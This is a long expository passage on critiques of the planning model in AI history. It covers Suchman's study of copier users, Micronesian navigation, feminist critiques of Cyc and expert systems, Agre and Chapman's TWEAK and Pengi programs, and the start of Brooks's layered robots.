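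In another case, the users had several pages to copy but put only the first one into the feeder, as older copiers required. The sensors detected paper, and the machine made four copies of that page. One user then asked, "So it made four of the first?" Anybody who knew the copier would have realized from this question what had gone wrong. But the question belonged in the first column, among the actions the machine could not detect, and the display only confirmed that the copies had been made. The user replaced the first page with the second and waited for the machine to continue, while the program waited for the feeder to be emptied so that it could finish the job.

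In the opposite case, a pair who wanted five copies became alarmed when only one appeared, although they had done nothing wrong. The machine was making the loose master copy it needed to produce the five. It had no sensor that could register their alarm, so it gave them no explanation.

### What a few novices can show

A few capable newcomers who cannot use a machine are enough to refute a claim by its designers that newcomers can use it without help. Suchman's columns also show where each misunderstanding began and why nobody corrected it. First-time users are particularly useful for this because practised users no longer have to work out what the instructions refer to.

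The study cannot show how common these troubles were. Suchman chose difficult tasks and selected excerpts she found revealing. She had no comparison group using printed instructions or a human instructor. The tapes provide a rough substitute, because in some pairs one partner read the instructions to the other. The partner reading would watch, wait, break an instruction into parts and offer to repeat it. Suchman also cites Julie Burke's 1982 dissertation, in which people received instructions for assembling a toy water pump. Burke found that whether instructions were spoken or written mattered less than whether the instructor and the learner could respond to each other. Face-to-face instructors started with short descriptions and watched whether the learner needed more. Those on the telephone adjusted their descriptions to what the learner said. Instructors who had to prepare everything in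 advance, for example on audio tape, tended to explain too much.

These findings support Suchman's account of repair, but they do not show that planning caused the trouble. The copier's sensors could not distinguish a single page from the first page of three. A policy with no fixed sequence of steps would have failed in the same way, because it would prescribe the same action whenever the sensor readings were the same. Suchman conceded in a footnote that a designer could add a test for the number of pages, but she regarded such a test as a substitute for what a human observer learns by listening to the users. A designer also has to anticipate the mistake to add a test for it. Both points are reasonable, but they concern what the machine could observe more than how it chose its next step.

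The users were following a designer's plan that they had never seen as a whole, so their difficulties count against the assumption that people following instructions are carrying out the designer's plan. They provide little evidence about Miller, Galanter and Pribram's claim that a person's own plan controls what that person does, and no evidence about experienced users, who may well have a fixed routine for making copies. Video also cannot show whether somebody has a plan in mind, and Gross and Suchman add that its tight frame leaves out much of the context.

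### Two navigators

Suchman's account of skilled action relied partly on a contrast between two kinds of navigator. She opened her thesis with her supervisor Gerald Berreman's summary of a 1964 article by the anthropologist Thomas Gladwin. A European navigator plots a course in advance and tries to stay on it throughout the voyage. If something unexpected happens, he changes the plan before he responds. A navigator from Truk (now Chuuk), in Micronesia, starts with an objective but no course. He steers by the wind, the waves, the stars and the sound of the water against the boat. He can point to his destination at any time, but he cannot describe how he will get there. Suchman used the European navigator to represent cognitive science's model of action, and wrote that all situated action is essentially "Trukese".

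Later research does not support this picture of Micronesian navigation. Gladwin himself, in *East Is a Big Bird* (1970), described how apprentices on the nearby atoll of Puluwat memorized star courses between islands. The cognitive scientist Edwin Hutchins explained the method in *Understanding Micronesian Navigation* (1983). Each star always rises at one point on the horizon and sets at another, so these points can serve as a compass. For each voyage, the navigator knows which star to steer by and which island to use as a reference. The reference island lies out of sight to one side of the route.

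The navigator imagines the canoe standing still while the islands move past it. The reference island moves backwards along the horizon from beneath one star point to beneath the next. Each of these movements marks a stage of the voyage, called an *etak*.

Suppose the voyage is 100 miles long, the reference island lies 50 miles to the side of the halfway point, and the star points are 22.5 degrees apart. At departure the island is 45 degrees ahead of a line at right angles to the canoe's path. It passes the next three star points after about 29, 50 and 71 miles, and at the end it is 45 degrees behind that line. The navigator cannot see the island, so he estimates the distance travelled from the canoe's speed and the time elapsed, and converts this into the island's bearing. He thus has a course and a way to track his progress along it. Hutchins argued that Western researchers had misunderstood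 the system because they pictured it from above, as on a chart, rather than from the canoe.

The European half of the contrast is also too simple. In *Cognition in the Wild* (1995), Hutchins described navigation on a United States Navy ship, where the crew fixed their position every few minutes near land. On one approach to harbour, the ship lost power and its gyrocompass failed. The crew had to do extra arithmetic for each bearing, and gradually found a way to share it that nobody had designed beforehand.

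Trukese and European navigators, then, both prepare a course and adapt to circumstances. This fits Suchman's claim that plans are resources, but it removes her main example of skilled action without a plan. She had already weakened the contrast in her 1987 book, arguing that purposeful action is always situated, however much people plan it, and that everyone acts like the Trukese even if some talk like Europeans.

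In the second edition, *Human-Machine Reconfigurations* (2007), Suchman described planning as itself a situated activity. People plot a course on a chart, for example, in particular circumstances and with the tools they have. As Duguid describes it, she left the original text almost unchanged and added new chapters around it and a running commentary in footnotes. She also considered theories that treat both people and machines as actors, but insisted on a lasting difference between them. Her revised view of planning answers the complaint that she treated plans and action as opposites. It is also harder to test, because if all action is situated, no observation of someone following a plan could count against it. The useful question is then how much a particular plan contributes to a particular activity.

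### Arithmetic in the supermarket

Suchman borrowed a shopping example from the philosopher John Searle. A shopping list specifies what to buy, but not which aisles to walk down or how to choose between brands. The anthropologist Jean Lave and her colleagues followed shoppers in southern California to see how they made such choices. In *Cognition in Practice* (1988), she reported that 25 shoppers got 98 per cent of their calculations right in the supermarket, but averaged 59 per cent on a written test of similar arithmetic. People with more schooling did better on the test, but not in the supermarket.

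One shopper found a packet of cheese that seemed too expensive for its weight. He looked through the bin for a packet of about the same weight and compared the prices instead of dividing price by weight. The comparison showed that one of the labels was wrong.

The gap between 98 and 59 per cent exaggerates the effect of the setting. In the supermarket, people could give up on a difficult calculation and choose by brand or cupboard space instead, whereas the researchers set the questions in the test. Lave regarded this freedom as part of everyday competence. But when her team gave the shoppers best-buy problems at home, where they could not choose the questions, they still got 93 per cent right. The familiar form of the problem seems to have mattered more than being in the shop. Lave's results are good evidence that people use arithmetic differently in practical tasks and school exercises,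 and that a written test can badly underestimate their ability. They do not show that the shoppers acted without plans, since a shopper comparing prices may still be following a list.

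## Feminist critiques of the reasoner without a body

Dreyfus and Suchman asked how people act, and feminist scholars of computing also asked which people the planning model describes. They argued that its designers had treated one kind of person as typical of everyone and left out the work other people do to make that person's reasoning possible.

The sociologist Dorothy Smith had criticized her discipline on similar grounds in the 1970s. She argued that a professional man could spend his day on abstract problems, as if he had no body, because a secretary typed his papers and a wife cooked his meals and looked after his children. Donna Haraway, a historian of science, argued in *Situated Knowledges* (1988) that everyone sees the world from some particular position, and that people who claim to see it from nowhere are hiding theirs. Dreyfus thought the body mattered because it gives people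 skills such as reaching for a cup, while these scholars also cared whose body it was and who took care of it.

### Whose common sense

The feminist philosopher Alison Adam applied this criticism to AI in *Artificial Knowing* (1998). Her chapter *The Knowing Subject in AI* draws on feminist objections to "S knows that p", a formula philosophers use to analyse knowledge, where S is the knower and p is a proposition such as "the book is on the glass". The formula treats knowers as interchangeable. The philosopher Lorraine Code had objected that this suits simple observations but not cases such as knowing another person, which depends on who S is and how the two are related. The formula also leaves out knowing how to do something, such as calming a baby.

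Adam's first case was Cyc, a project Douglas Lenat founded in 1984 to overcome a weakness of expert systems. These programs apply rules taken from specialists to a narrow field such as medicine, and they tended to fail unpredictably at the edges of that field. Keyes and Creel (2022) explain in *Artificial Knowing Otherwise* that a program that recommends painkiller doses might have no information about how injuries from a fall differ from those in a car crash. Lenat wanted to give a machine the millions of things that people assume everybody else knows, and his engineers entered them one by one.

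In one entry, the engineers labelled as knowledge, rather than belief, the claim that a driver in late twentieth-century America is unlikely to get a speeding ticket for going less than 5 miles an hour over the limit. Adam objected that a driver's chances may also depend on age, race, gender and type of car. Her example shows that the entry is incomplete, but not that it is false, because a ticket could be unlikely for every group even if the police stop some groups far more often than others.

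Cyc's treatment of disagreement is better evidence for Adam's argument. The program could hold rival theories if its engineers considered them of similar intellectual standing, as in economics. Otherwise the engineers had to label at least one of the conflicting views as mere belief, usually the minority's. They called the view that Cyc treated as knowledge "TheWorldAsTheBuildersOfCycBelieveItToBe". Adam concluded that middle-class professional men had supplied the common sense for everyone. In the formula "S knows that p", Cyc stored p, the thing known, without recording S, the person who knows it.

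### Whose problem-solving

Adam's second case was Soar, a successor to the General Problem Solver. Allen Newell offered Soar as a theory of human thought in general. Adam traced the evidence for it to experiments by Newell and Simon in which young male students at the Carnegie Institute of Technology worked on rather artificial puzzles.

Psychologists often study students, and a narrow sample can reveal a mechanism that everyone shares. Researchers can test whether it has by giving other people the same problems. Adam therefore identified a generalization that the experiments did not test, but did not show that it was wrong.

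She also pointed out that the students had to work alone. Whoever the subjects were, such experiments could not show how much people rely on one another to solve problems. Suchman's copier users, for instance, had worked out much of what was going on by talking to a partner. Adam drew on the philosopher Annette Baier, who argued that people become capable of independent thought only through years of depending on others.

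*Expert Systems*, a student's web page about the book, gives Adam's example of a problem that would defeat Soar: how to cook a meal and fetch the children from school most efficiently. A planner can solve this kind of problem if only timing matters. It becomes harder if the cook must judge from a child's face whether to abandon the meal, because someone would have to describe the look to the program beforehand.

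Adam also proposed programs of her own. One was a legal expert system that would show injured people similar past cases and leave them to decide whether to go ahead, so that their own knowledge counted. Such systems usually predicted whether a case would succeed. She also suggested a language program based on how women repair misunderstandings in conversation, though she admitted that her model of women's speech was white, middle-class and Anglo-American.

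### Forsythe among the engineers

Adam worked mainly from published accounts of AI systems. Diana Forsythe, an anthropologist whose parents were both computer scientists, spent years in the laboratories where researchers built expert systems. These researchers, who called themselves knowledge engineers, typically interviewed a specialist and turned the answers into rules.

Forsythe found that knowledge engineers thought of knowledge as something an expert could state and they could extract. They paid little attention to what experts did but could not describe. Engineers who built medical programs realized that a physician knew more than the programs' rules contained, but they assumed that the rest was more rules.

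The engineers were similarly selective about what they called work. In *The construction of work in artificial intelligence* (1993), Forsythe reported that they counted writing programs and solving conceptual problems, but tended to leave out meetings and looking after the laboratory's computers. She called such omissions deletions. The engineers studied the experts in the same way, so the programs they built lacked whatever the experts also left out of their descriptions. Forsythe thought this helped to explain why expert systems "fall off the knowledge cliff", meaning that they perform well on familiar cases and fail abruptly on others.

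Her fieldwork is good evidence for the deletions but weaker evidence that they caused the failures, because she did not compare these programs with similar ones whose builders had watched experts at work. In *Knowledge versus Knowledge Representation*, an essay for an MIT course, Roy argues instead that engineers have a narrow notion of knowledge because they must write it in a restrictive formal language. If he is right, watching experts would not be enough, because the engineers would still have no way to write down much of what they saw. Both explanations may be partly correct.

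### Explaining migraine

Forsythe joined a project at the University of Pittsburgh to build a program that explained migraine to patients, which gave her a chance to change how engineers worked. *Using ethnography to build a working system* (Forsythe, 1992) describes how the first year's fieldwork made the team rethink its design.

*An intelligent interactive system for delivering individualized information to patients* (Buchanan, Moore and colleagues, 1995) describes a project whose team had expected patients to know little about migraine and to want textbook information about its physiology and the side effects of drugs. Neurologists agreed. The fieldworkers then spent 70 hours observing 78 neurology patients, 29 of whom had headaches, and interviewed 12 people with migraine outside the clinic. They collected 166 questions that patients wanted answered. Patients knew a great deal about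 their own migraines. They most wanted to know whether they had something serious, such as a brain tumour, and many had never asked their doctor. How the drugs worked came near the bottom of the list.

The team therefore had the program raise the fear of a tumour or stroke with every patient. The program planned its explanations much as STRIPS planned a robot's movements, except that its operators were meant to change what the patient believed. One goal was to relieve a patient's fear that migraine would last for ever. For one woman, the program displayed a sentence saying that migraine often improves after menopause and then recorded the goal as achieved. If she still asked whether she would have migraine all her life, it chose a longer answer and referred back to the earlier one, whereas Suchman's copier had displayed the same instruction again. But the migraine program, too, had no evidence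 that the patient felt reassured.

All sixteen people who tried the system liked it. Fifteen found the information useful, but only nine thought it would help them manage their headaches, and eight found something in it confusing or inappropriate. Buchanan and colleagues acknowledge that they measured patients' opinions, not their health. An interviewer also sat with each patient and helped when necessary.

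Forsythe, a co-author of this favourable report, later wrote a much more critical account called *New Bottles, Old Wine*. According to Ferguson's *Necessary Reading* (2002), Forsythe observed that the team included two physicians but no nurses, although nurses saw more of the patients and had more experience teaching them. Four other members of the team had migraine. They told her in private about their pain and how little medicine had helped, but in meetings they spoke only as professionals and let the doctors speak for patients. The builders also left out domestic violence as a possible cause of women's migraines, although the interviews had suggested it. Twelve interviews were too few to show how common this was, but they were a reason for the team to ask about it.

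The two accounts are compatible. The fieldwork changed which questions the program answered and in what order, but the answers still relied on the doctor's authority. The information sheet told patients not to worry because a doctor had diagnosed migraine and found nothing wrong in the physical examination. Hiring an anthropologist did not give patients or nurses a say in the design.

### Agency in arrangements of people and machines

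Adam and Forsythe asked whose knowledge designers put into a machine. In *Human-Machine Reconfigurations*, Suchman questioned whether either people or machines are self-contained agents. She argued that agency, the capacity to act, is an effect of how people and machines are arranged, not a property each has separately.

Suchman (2016), in *Feminist Research at the Digital/Material Boundary*, bases this argument on the work of Karen Barad, a physicist and feminist theorist. Barad holds that individuals emerge from their relations rather than existing before them. This is a claim about the nature of reality, which case studies can hardly prove. Suchman's examples support the more modest claim that what people can do, and sometimes what they want, depends on the arrangement they are part of.

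One example is Andrea, a civil engineer who was designing a road junction for a new bridge near San Francisco. She had walked around under the bridge and discussed the junction at community meetings, and she drew on both when she looked at the design on her screen. The software also let her do things with the junction that she could not do on site. Neither Andrea nor the software alone could have produced the design in this way.

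The anthropologist Natasha Schüll studied digital gambling machines in Las Vegas. Their designers reduce the movements needed to place a bet, fit chairs that keep the player's blood circulating, and adjust the software to the player's pace. Compulsive gamblers told Schüll that they played to keep playing, not to win. A decision theorist could represent this with a utility function that values time at the machine above money. But the designers helped produce that preference, whereas expected utility theory takes an agent's preferences as given.

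If agency belongs to the whole arrangement, nobody in particular may seem responsible for the results. Suchman argued that designers must still answer for their own part in it, an idea she called "located accountabilities". Adam similarly argued that the members of a system should take collective responsibility for a disaster such as an oil spill.

Suchman's account of agency also explains her objection to humanlike machines. Their builders usually imitate an individual who perceives, thinks and acts alone, which draws attention away from the people who make the machine's performance possible. Suchman analysed a video that visitors had made of Mertz, a talking robot in a lobby at MIT. The researchers were interested in how accurately it recognized faces and words, but Suchman noticed how hard the visitors worked to hold a conversation with it. They acted in exaggerated ways that suited the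 robot, then turned to each other in puzzlement and laughter.

One video of an experimental robot is limited evidence, and a better robot would need less help. But Suchman also objected to the aim of building lookalikes, and building better robots would not address that objection. She and Claudia Castañeda wrote about a robot orangutan to show how building lookalikes narrows people's ideas of what machines could be. They drew on Haraway's remark that scientists treat children, apes and computer programs as "almost minds".

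### Origins and performance

A defender of AI can accept much of this history and reply that a program's origin does not decide whether it works. *A computerized expert system for diagnosing primary headache* supports this reply. Researchers in Tehran tested a program that applied simple rules based on an international classification of headaches. They tried it on 80 patients, 62 of them women, and it agreed with a neurologist in 78 cases. The figure is less impressive than it looks, because a program that always answered "migraine" would have agreed in 71 cases, but this program also got seven of the other nine right.

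Adam and Forsythe could answer that a program's origin affects what its builders count as working. The Tehran researchers tested whether their program agreed with a neurologist, but a program could pass that test without addressing the question that most worried patients in Pittsburgh. The researchers also stressed how much the program depended on an interviewer to get accurate answers from patients, so the result depended partly on the interviewer's skill. Knowing who built a program, and for whom, suggests where it may fail, but only a test on the people and questions concerned can show that it does.

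### Data from millions of people

Most current AI systems learn from text, images and records that millions of people have produced, rather than depending on a few engineers to type in common sense. This seems to remove the single knower that Adam criticized.

Speeding tickets show why more data may not be enough. Suppose 1,000 people drive slightly too fast, and the police ticket 1 per cent of the 900 who belong to one group and 10 per cent of the 100 who belong to another. The overall rate is 1.9 per cent. A program that does not record the group will give everyone this figure, even with data on a million drivers in the same proportions. A program that records the group can give each driver the right figure, which improves on Cyc's single entry, but somebody has to decide that the group is worth recording.

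Adam's objection applies less to language models than to Cyc, because they can learn any distinction that people often write about and can describe an issue from many points of view when a user asks. It still applies to their default answers, which depend on who wrote the training text and how developers trained the model afterwards.

Keyes and Creel make a similar point about search engines, which rank results by what most people are supposed to want. They cite Safiya Noble's finding that image searches for "business attire" returned only white men in suits. Including more people does not always solve the problem. When critics showed that facial recognition was biased, companies used the criticism to justify collecting images of a wider range of faces, which extended surveillance to more people.

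Keyes and Creel prefer designs that keep different perspectives visible. In one example, nine of the first ten results in a search for climate change papers come from North America and Western Europe. A method called divergent shuffle would instead show two papers from each of five regions. Keyes and Creel accept that this method would be wrong for a medical program, which should recommend the most likely diagnosis.

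Keyes and Creel also recommend federated learning, in which people's data stay on their own devices and only what the model has learned from them is shared. A central organization usually chooses the problem, so they favour a version in which participants can set their own goals. They grant that even this would not change who produces the data or whose knowledge people take seriously.

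## Agre and Chapman's attempt to reform AI from within

Dreyfus and Adam judged AI from outside the field, while Philip Agre and David Chapman tried to build a replacement for the planning model as graduate students at MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory in the 1980s. Chapman had begun by trying to get a planner to work, and Agre had begun by writing down what happened when he washed the dishes.

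### Planning for several goals at once

Chapman needed a planner for a larger program and decided to copy Sacerdoti's NOAH. After reading Sacerdoti's account four times and writing three misconceived versions, he had a planner that worked, but he did not know why. In *Planning for Conjunctive Goals*, Chapman (1985) therefore reduced NOAH and related planners to a simple program called TWEAK, about which he could prove theorems. The work appeared in a journal in 1987.

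A conjunctive goal consists of several conditions that must all hold at the end. The standard example of why such goals are difficult is the Sussman anomaly, named after Gerald Sussman, whose program could solve it only with what he called a hack. Block C sits on block A, and block B stands beside them on the table. The goal is to get A onto B and B onto C, moving one block at a time. A program that works on the two conditions separately runs into trouble because achieving either one first blocks the other. If it first puts B on C, A is trapped under both blocks. If it first clears A and puts it on B, it can't move B without taking A off again.

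TWEAK starts with two moves, A onto B and B onto C, and leaves their order open. A block must be clear before it can move, so B has to go onto C before A goes onto B. C is still on top of A, so TWEAK adds a step that moves C to the table. C must also be clear when it moves, so this step has to come before B goes onto C. The finished plan moves C to the table, then B onto C, then A onto B.

Before Chapman's program TWEAK has settled the order of a plan's steps, it has to determine whether a condition will hold in every order the plan allows. Ten unordered steps have 3,628,800 possible orders. Chapman found a test that gives the right answer without going through them all. The number of combinations it examines grows with the cube of the number of steps, to about a thousand for ten steps. He proved that TWEAK finds a plan whenever one exists and that its plans are correct.

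However, the test works only if each action has the same effects in every situation, as in STRIPS. Suppose block D has room for two other blocks, and an unfinished plan puts A, B and C on it in no particular order. B and C together take up the space A needs, but neither does alone, so the test misses the problem. Chapman proved that checking an unfinished plan becomes NP-hard once effects can depend on the situation, so every known method can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the plan.

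Chapman also proved that planning in general is undecidable, meaning that no program can determine in every case whether a plan exists. His proof turns any computation into a planning problem whose solution is a record of that computation. A program that could always determine whether a plan exists could therefore also determine whether any computation ever stops, which Alan Turing had shown no program can do.

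Chapman warned that this theorem was weaker than it looked, because his proof assumed an infinite number of facts at the start. *Complexity, decidability and undecidability results for domain-independent planning* (Erol, Nau and Subrahmanian, 1995) settled the question he had left open by showing that planning is undecidable even from a finite starting situation, if a plan may mention unlimited objects and actions can delete facts. If the set of objects is fixed and finite, planning is decidable but can still take an enormous amount of time. Erol and colleagues also found that conditional effects make it no harder to determine whether a plan exists, although many researchers had concluded otherwise from Chapman's result about checking unfinished plans.

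These theorems describe the hardest cases of a general problem, so they limit every method of solving it, including improvisation. They do not show that people avoid planning, but Chapman ended by doubting that people plan in this way. He suggested, citing only anecdotal evidence, that people do something easy and fix it when it fails. He added that "planning" might as well mean "computation", since any computation can take the form of a planning problem.

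### Notebooks on everyday life

Agre (1997) recalls that every research topic he had tried led back to a technique others had already worked out. He wanted real examples of planning, so he began filling notebooks with episodes from his own day in as much detail as he could remember, and invented names for whatever seemed relevant to a technical question. A "hassle" is a small trouble that recurs in a routine, such as cutlery sliding into the waste disposal unit during the washing-up. After writing up one hassle, he started noticing similar ones in other activities. He kept this up for about two years and discussed the results with Chapman.

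Agre also sought out people who claimed to know what was wrong with AI, including Dreyfus and Suchman, who got him to read Heidegger and Garfinkel. At first he could not understand their books, because he read every text as the specification of a machine.

Agre (1988) set out the resulting theory in *The Dynamic Structure of Everyday Life*. He argued that everyday life is almost entirely routine, that the world is mostly benign, and that people continually decide afresh what to do. Like Suchman, he accepted that they also use plans. Deciding afresh need not take much work, because one moment is usually much like the last. A program can store the reasons behind each conclusion and reuse the conclusion whenever the same reasons hold. Agre wrote a program that did this in a world of toy blocks, and called the process a running argument.

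The notebooks are weak evidence for the theory because one person was describing his own actions from memory, and he noticed that the exercise was changing his routines. AI researchers did not mind where ideas came from as long as the resulting program worked, and by that standard the notebooks were good enough. But they cannot be used to show how much other people rely on plans.

### How Pengi played

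The two students became known for Pengi, a program Chapman wrote with some help from Agre. In *Pengi*, Agre and Chapman (1987) presented the program as one whose activity looks planned although it has no explicit model of the world.

Pengi played a version of the commercial video game Pengo. The player uses a joystick and a button to move a penguin around a board of ice cubes while bees chase it. A bee that gets close enough stings the penguin to death. The penguin and the bees can also kick ice cubes. A kicked cube slides until it hits something and kills any bee or penguin in its way. The bees tend to fly towards the penguin, but change direction at random every few seconds.

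Pengi has a visual system and a central system. The visual system can perform a small set of operations that would be useful in many tasks. It can check whether two things are in line or whether anything lies between two points, and it can look for an object of a certain colour near a given spot. It can also place a marker on an object and keep it there as the object moves. A visual routine is a series of these operations that answers a question about the game.

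The central system is a network of logic gates with no memory. Its output at any moment depends only on its input at that moment. The two systems work together in a continuous cycle:

1. The visual system reports facts about the marked objects, for example that the bee Pengi is attacking is in line with an ice cube.
2. The reports pass through the network, whose connections Agre and Chapman had designed for the situations they expected.
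3. The network's output moves the penguin or makes it kick, and also tells the visual system what to look for next.
4. The game moves on, and new reports reach the network.

Pengi's best trick requires two kicks. When a bee is not in line with any ice cube, Pengi looks for a cube that it could kick against a second one, so that the first would stop in line with the bee. After the first kick, one marker follows the sliding cube. An operation starts from that marker, moves ahead in the direction of the slide and drops another marker on the first thing it meets, which is where the cube will stop. Pengi then moves the penguin behind the cube and kicks the cube at the bee.

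Pengi kicks the second time because it now detects a penguin, a cube and a bee in a row with nothing between them, whereas a conventional program would kick because that was the next step of its plan. If the bee flies off, Pengi no longer has this reason to kick and does something else. If another bee moves into a better position, Pengi can attack that one instead. Agre pointed out that a monitoring program such as PLANEX can detect that a plan is failing, but not that a different plan has become better.

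In 1988 Agre said that Pengi played the game a little better than he did and won from time to time. Chapman, an expert player, used tactics that neither man could describe well enough to build into Pengi. Agre argued that a planner would need far more complicated machinery to perform the same trick, but he did not report testing Pengi against one.

Pengi does without a stored plan partly because its designers did the planning. They foresaw the trick with the two cubes and wired the network accordingly. In decision theory, such a network is called a policy. The markers also serve as memory, because Pengi can follow a particular cube only by keeping a marker on it. Matthew Ginsberg soon objected that such a network would become impossibly large for harder tasks, and Chapman replied in *Penguins Can Make Cake*. Vera and Simon later argued that Pengi used symbols after all.

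### Deictic representation

Pengi uses what Agre called deictic representation, which identifies things by their role in the agent's current activity. Its network represents "the bee I am attacking" and "the ice cube I am kicking". A conventional program would give every object in the game a name, such as BEE-34 or ICE-CUBE-61, and record its position. If Pengi switches from one bee to another, the second becomes "the bee I am attacking" and the same connections apply to it.

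Referring to objects by their role can greatly reduce the number of combinations a rule must cover. Suppose there are 50 named objects and a rule has three variables: if bee *x* is in line with cube *y*, and cube *z* is not in the way, kick *y*. If each variable can stand for any object, there are 50 × 50 × 50 = 125,000 ways to fill in the rule, or 117,600 if the three objects must be different. A rule about "the block I am pushing" can be filled in only one way, because only one block has that role at a time. This mattered particularly for Pengi, since a fixed network without variables would need separate connections for every combination.

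The figure of 125,000 overstates the practical advantage, because a well-written program would not try an ice cube where a rule calls for a bee. Deictic representation also shifts some of the work to the visual system, which has to find a suitable bee and mark it before the network can apply a rule about the bee it is attacking.

Agre expected the same idea to explain how people transfer skills. Someone who has learned what to do when "the cup I am drinking from" is empty can do it with any cup. However, the agent loses track of which cup it is. This rarely matters with cups, but a nurse has to know which of two patients has already had a dose, even if each is "the patient in front of me" in turn. Agre thought that keeping track of objects' identities usually hindered an agent, and that language could supply those identities when necessary. He conceded that somebody still has to choose the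 roles. A designer could use "the cup I am drinking from", "the china teacup I am drinking from" or both, and he and Chapman made these choices themselves for Pengi.

In *The Thing That We Tried Didn't Work Very Well* (2002), Sarah Finney, Natalia Gardiol and colleagues tested whether a program could learn with a deictic representation. The colleagues included Leslie Kaelbling, whose research in the 1980s had been close to Agre's. The team used reinforcement learning in a simple world of blocks and compared two deictic representations with a plain description of every block. The programs with deictic representations learned worse. This is not very surprising, because a program that perceives only the objects it has marked cannot distinguish two situations that differ only in other objects, and it has to learn where to put its markers as well as what to do. Pengi had neither difficulty, because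 Agre and Chapman wrote its visual routines by hand and it could look anywhere on the board.

Platt, Kohler and Gualtieri had more success with robot arms in *Deictic Image Mapping* (2019). They described each possible movement by an image centred on the hand's destination, so what a robot learned about putting a peg in one hole carried over to holes in other positions. Here too the designers decided in advance what the image should centre on. The two results suggest that deictic representation helps when someone has already worked out what the system should attend to.

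### The view from above

Agre himself was disappointed with Pengi, writing in 1997 that it was not the clear-cut alternative he and Chapman had hoped for. Pengi saw the whole board from above, as the player of a video game does. It had no body apart from a cartoon penguin and no real location, so any part of the screen might matter at any moment. A cook, by contrast, stands in one place, facing one way, and can count on the cups staying in the cupboard. Pengi's world was full of randomly moving enemies, and Pengi could keep track of an object only by following it across the screen.

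Agre found the same fault in his earlier program. In its world, as in many AI papers, the blocks had letters written on them, so the program never had to work out which block a name referred to. He thought both programs repeated a confusion common in AI between a representation and the thing it represents. The game was also a poor test of his claim that everyday life takes place in a mostly friendly world, because nearly everything that moves in the game is trying to kill the player.

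### Critical technical practice

Agre wanted to understand why a deliberate attempt to break with AI's assumptions had reproduced some of them. Part of his answer was that words such as "planning" have both a narrow and a broad meaning. "Planning" is a technical term for particular kinds of program, but it also describes any behaviour that looks purposeful or orderly. Agre traced this double meaning to Miller, Galanter and Pribram, whose "Plan" was sometimes a feedback loop and sometimes a branching structure like a linguist's diagram of a sentence. Anyone who said that people do not plan, meaning that they do not run stored programs, seemed to AI researchers to be saying that behaviour has no order.

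Chapman's remark that "planning" might as well mean "computation" supports this diagnosis. But Agre's own term, "improvisation", is just as broad. In his thesis, improvisation may involve ideas about the future and may use plans, so it is hard to think of an action that would not qualify. The two theories do, however, make different predictions. If the bee flies away before the second kick, a program that simply executes its plan will kick the cube anyway, and Pengi will not.

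AI researchers told Agre that if his ideas were better, he should write a program that outperformed theirs. He thought this demand unfair. It kept criticism out of print unless it came with a new system, and it confused engineering with science: a program can work well even if its builder's claims about human knowledge or learning are false. He gave four reasons why alternatives are so hard to build:

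- Researchers find it hard to become aware of all the assumptions behind their methods. Agre needed a few years' distance to see what the view from above had done to Pengi.
- A new intuition about activity does not easily become a new technique.
- Other researchers can describe any new technique in the old vocabulary and conclude that it is nothing new.
- A working system needs several techniques at once, and the ones its builders borrow pull the new one back towards the old approach.

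Agre admitted that people who call an idea "nothing new" are usually partly right. He and Winograd had each published arguments that the other's technical ideas were less original than they sounded, and Agre later decided that both were partly right.

Agre proposed a critical technical practice, meaning technical work that reflects critically on its own assumptions and language. In his view, a critic who thinks a project rests on a mistaken idea of human activity should work out what trouble the mistake ought to cause in practice, then look for that trouble in the program. If the trouble is there, the critic should use it to reformulate the idea and try again, rather than declare that AI has failed. Agre did this with Pengi, which had constant difficulty keeping track of everything. Another engineer might just have added more markers, but Agre took the difficulty as a sign that an agent without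 a body cannot tell what is near and what can wait.

Researchers cannot tell from an impasse alone which assumption is at fault. Chapman's theorems could mean that people do not plan, but he also listed other responses, such as accepting plans that occasionally fail or giving up on a general-purpose planner. Agre also advised critics who do not find the trouble they predicted to ask whether notation, vague language or the design of the experiments has hidden it. This is a reasonable first step, but if critics can always repeat it, no result will ever count against them. Agre's method therefore works best when critics say beforehand what the trouble will look like, and researchers can test the diagnosis by changing the suspect assumption and seeing whether the trouble goes away.

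### Whether AI changed

Agre left it to others to judge whether he had reformed AI. The paper on Pengi was widely cited, but he suspected that this was partly due to a new military interest in battlefield robots. By 1997, research on programs that interact closely with their surroundings had become one accepted approach among several. Brooks, Rosenschein and Kaelbling had been working along similar lines with less philosophy, so the spread of such programs does not show that AI researchers had become more critical of their own assumptions. By then Agre had moved to the social sciences because he felt he had said all he could by writing programs.

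On his website Meaningness, Chapman quotes the opening of a 2015 article on embodied cognition and says that he and Agre wrote practically the same paper in 1986. The resemblance shows that the idea lasted, but it doesn't establish that anyone got it from Agre and Chapman.

Masis (2014), in *Making AI Philosophical Again*, concludes that Agre's project failed as an attempt to program Heidegger. He argues that human existence is open in a way that no mechanism can capture, so any program based on Heidegger turns his account into something else. Readers who do not accept Heidegger's account of existence have little reason to accept this limit, and Agre's own criticisms of Pengi were more specific, namely that it had no body and saw everything from above. Masis thinks Agre's lasting contribution was to make technical practice reflect on its history and philosophical commitments. This is a fair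 description of what Agre asked for, but Agre himself testified that AI had never had much of a critical practice of this kind. Some AI researchers have since used critical technical practice, and *The Centers and Margins of Modeling Humans in Well-being Technologies* (2025) recounts its use in human-computer interaction research.

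## Brooks's robots and the defence of planning

Agre and Chapman's Pengi operated only in a video game. Rodney Brooks, who worked at the same laboratory, built robots that moved around its offices while people were there. He became the best-known opponent of the planning model in robotics. Some of the strongest defences of planning were replies to Brooks, Agre and Chapman.

### Robots built in layers

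Shakey's programs divided its work into stages: modelling the room, planning, and carrying out the plan. In *Intelligence Without Representation*, Brooks (1991) proposed dividing a robot's control system into layers by activity instead. Each layer would connect sensors to motors and produce a complete behaviour, such as avoiding obstacles, without depending on layers added later.

His first robot, Allen, had three layers:

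- The first kept it from hitting things. A ring of sonar sensors measured the distance to nearby objects, and the robot moved away from any that came close.
- The second made it wander by choosing a new direction about every ten seconds.
- The third looked for distant places and steered towards them.

The layers consisted of finite state machines, simple devices that switch between a few internal states when messages arrive. A higher layer could briefly replace or block the messages in a lower one. When Allen headed for the far end of a room, the third layer overrode the second layer's random directions while the first kept avoiding obstacles. If the third layer failed, Allen could still wander safely.

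Brooks's slogan was that it is better to use the world as its own model. A planner that records a chair's position must correct the record when somebody moves the chair. Brooks's robot Allen kept no such record and measured the distance again.

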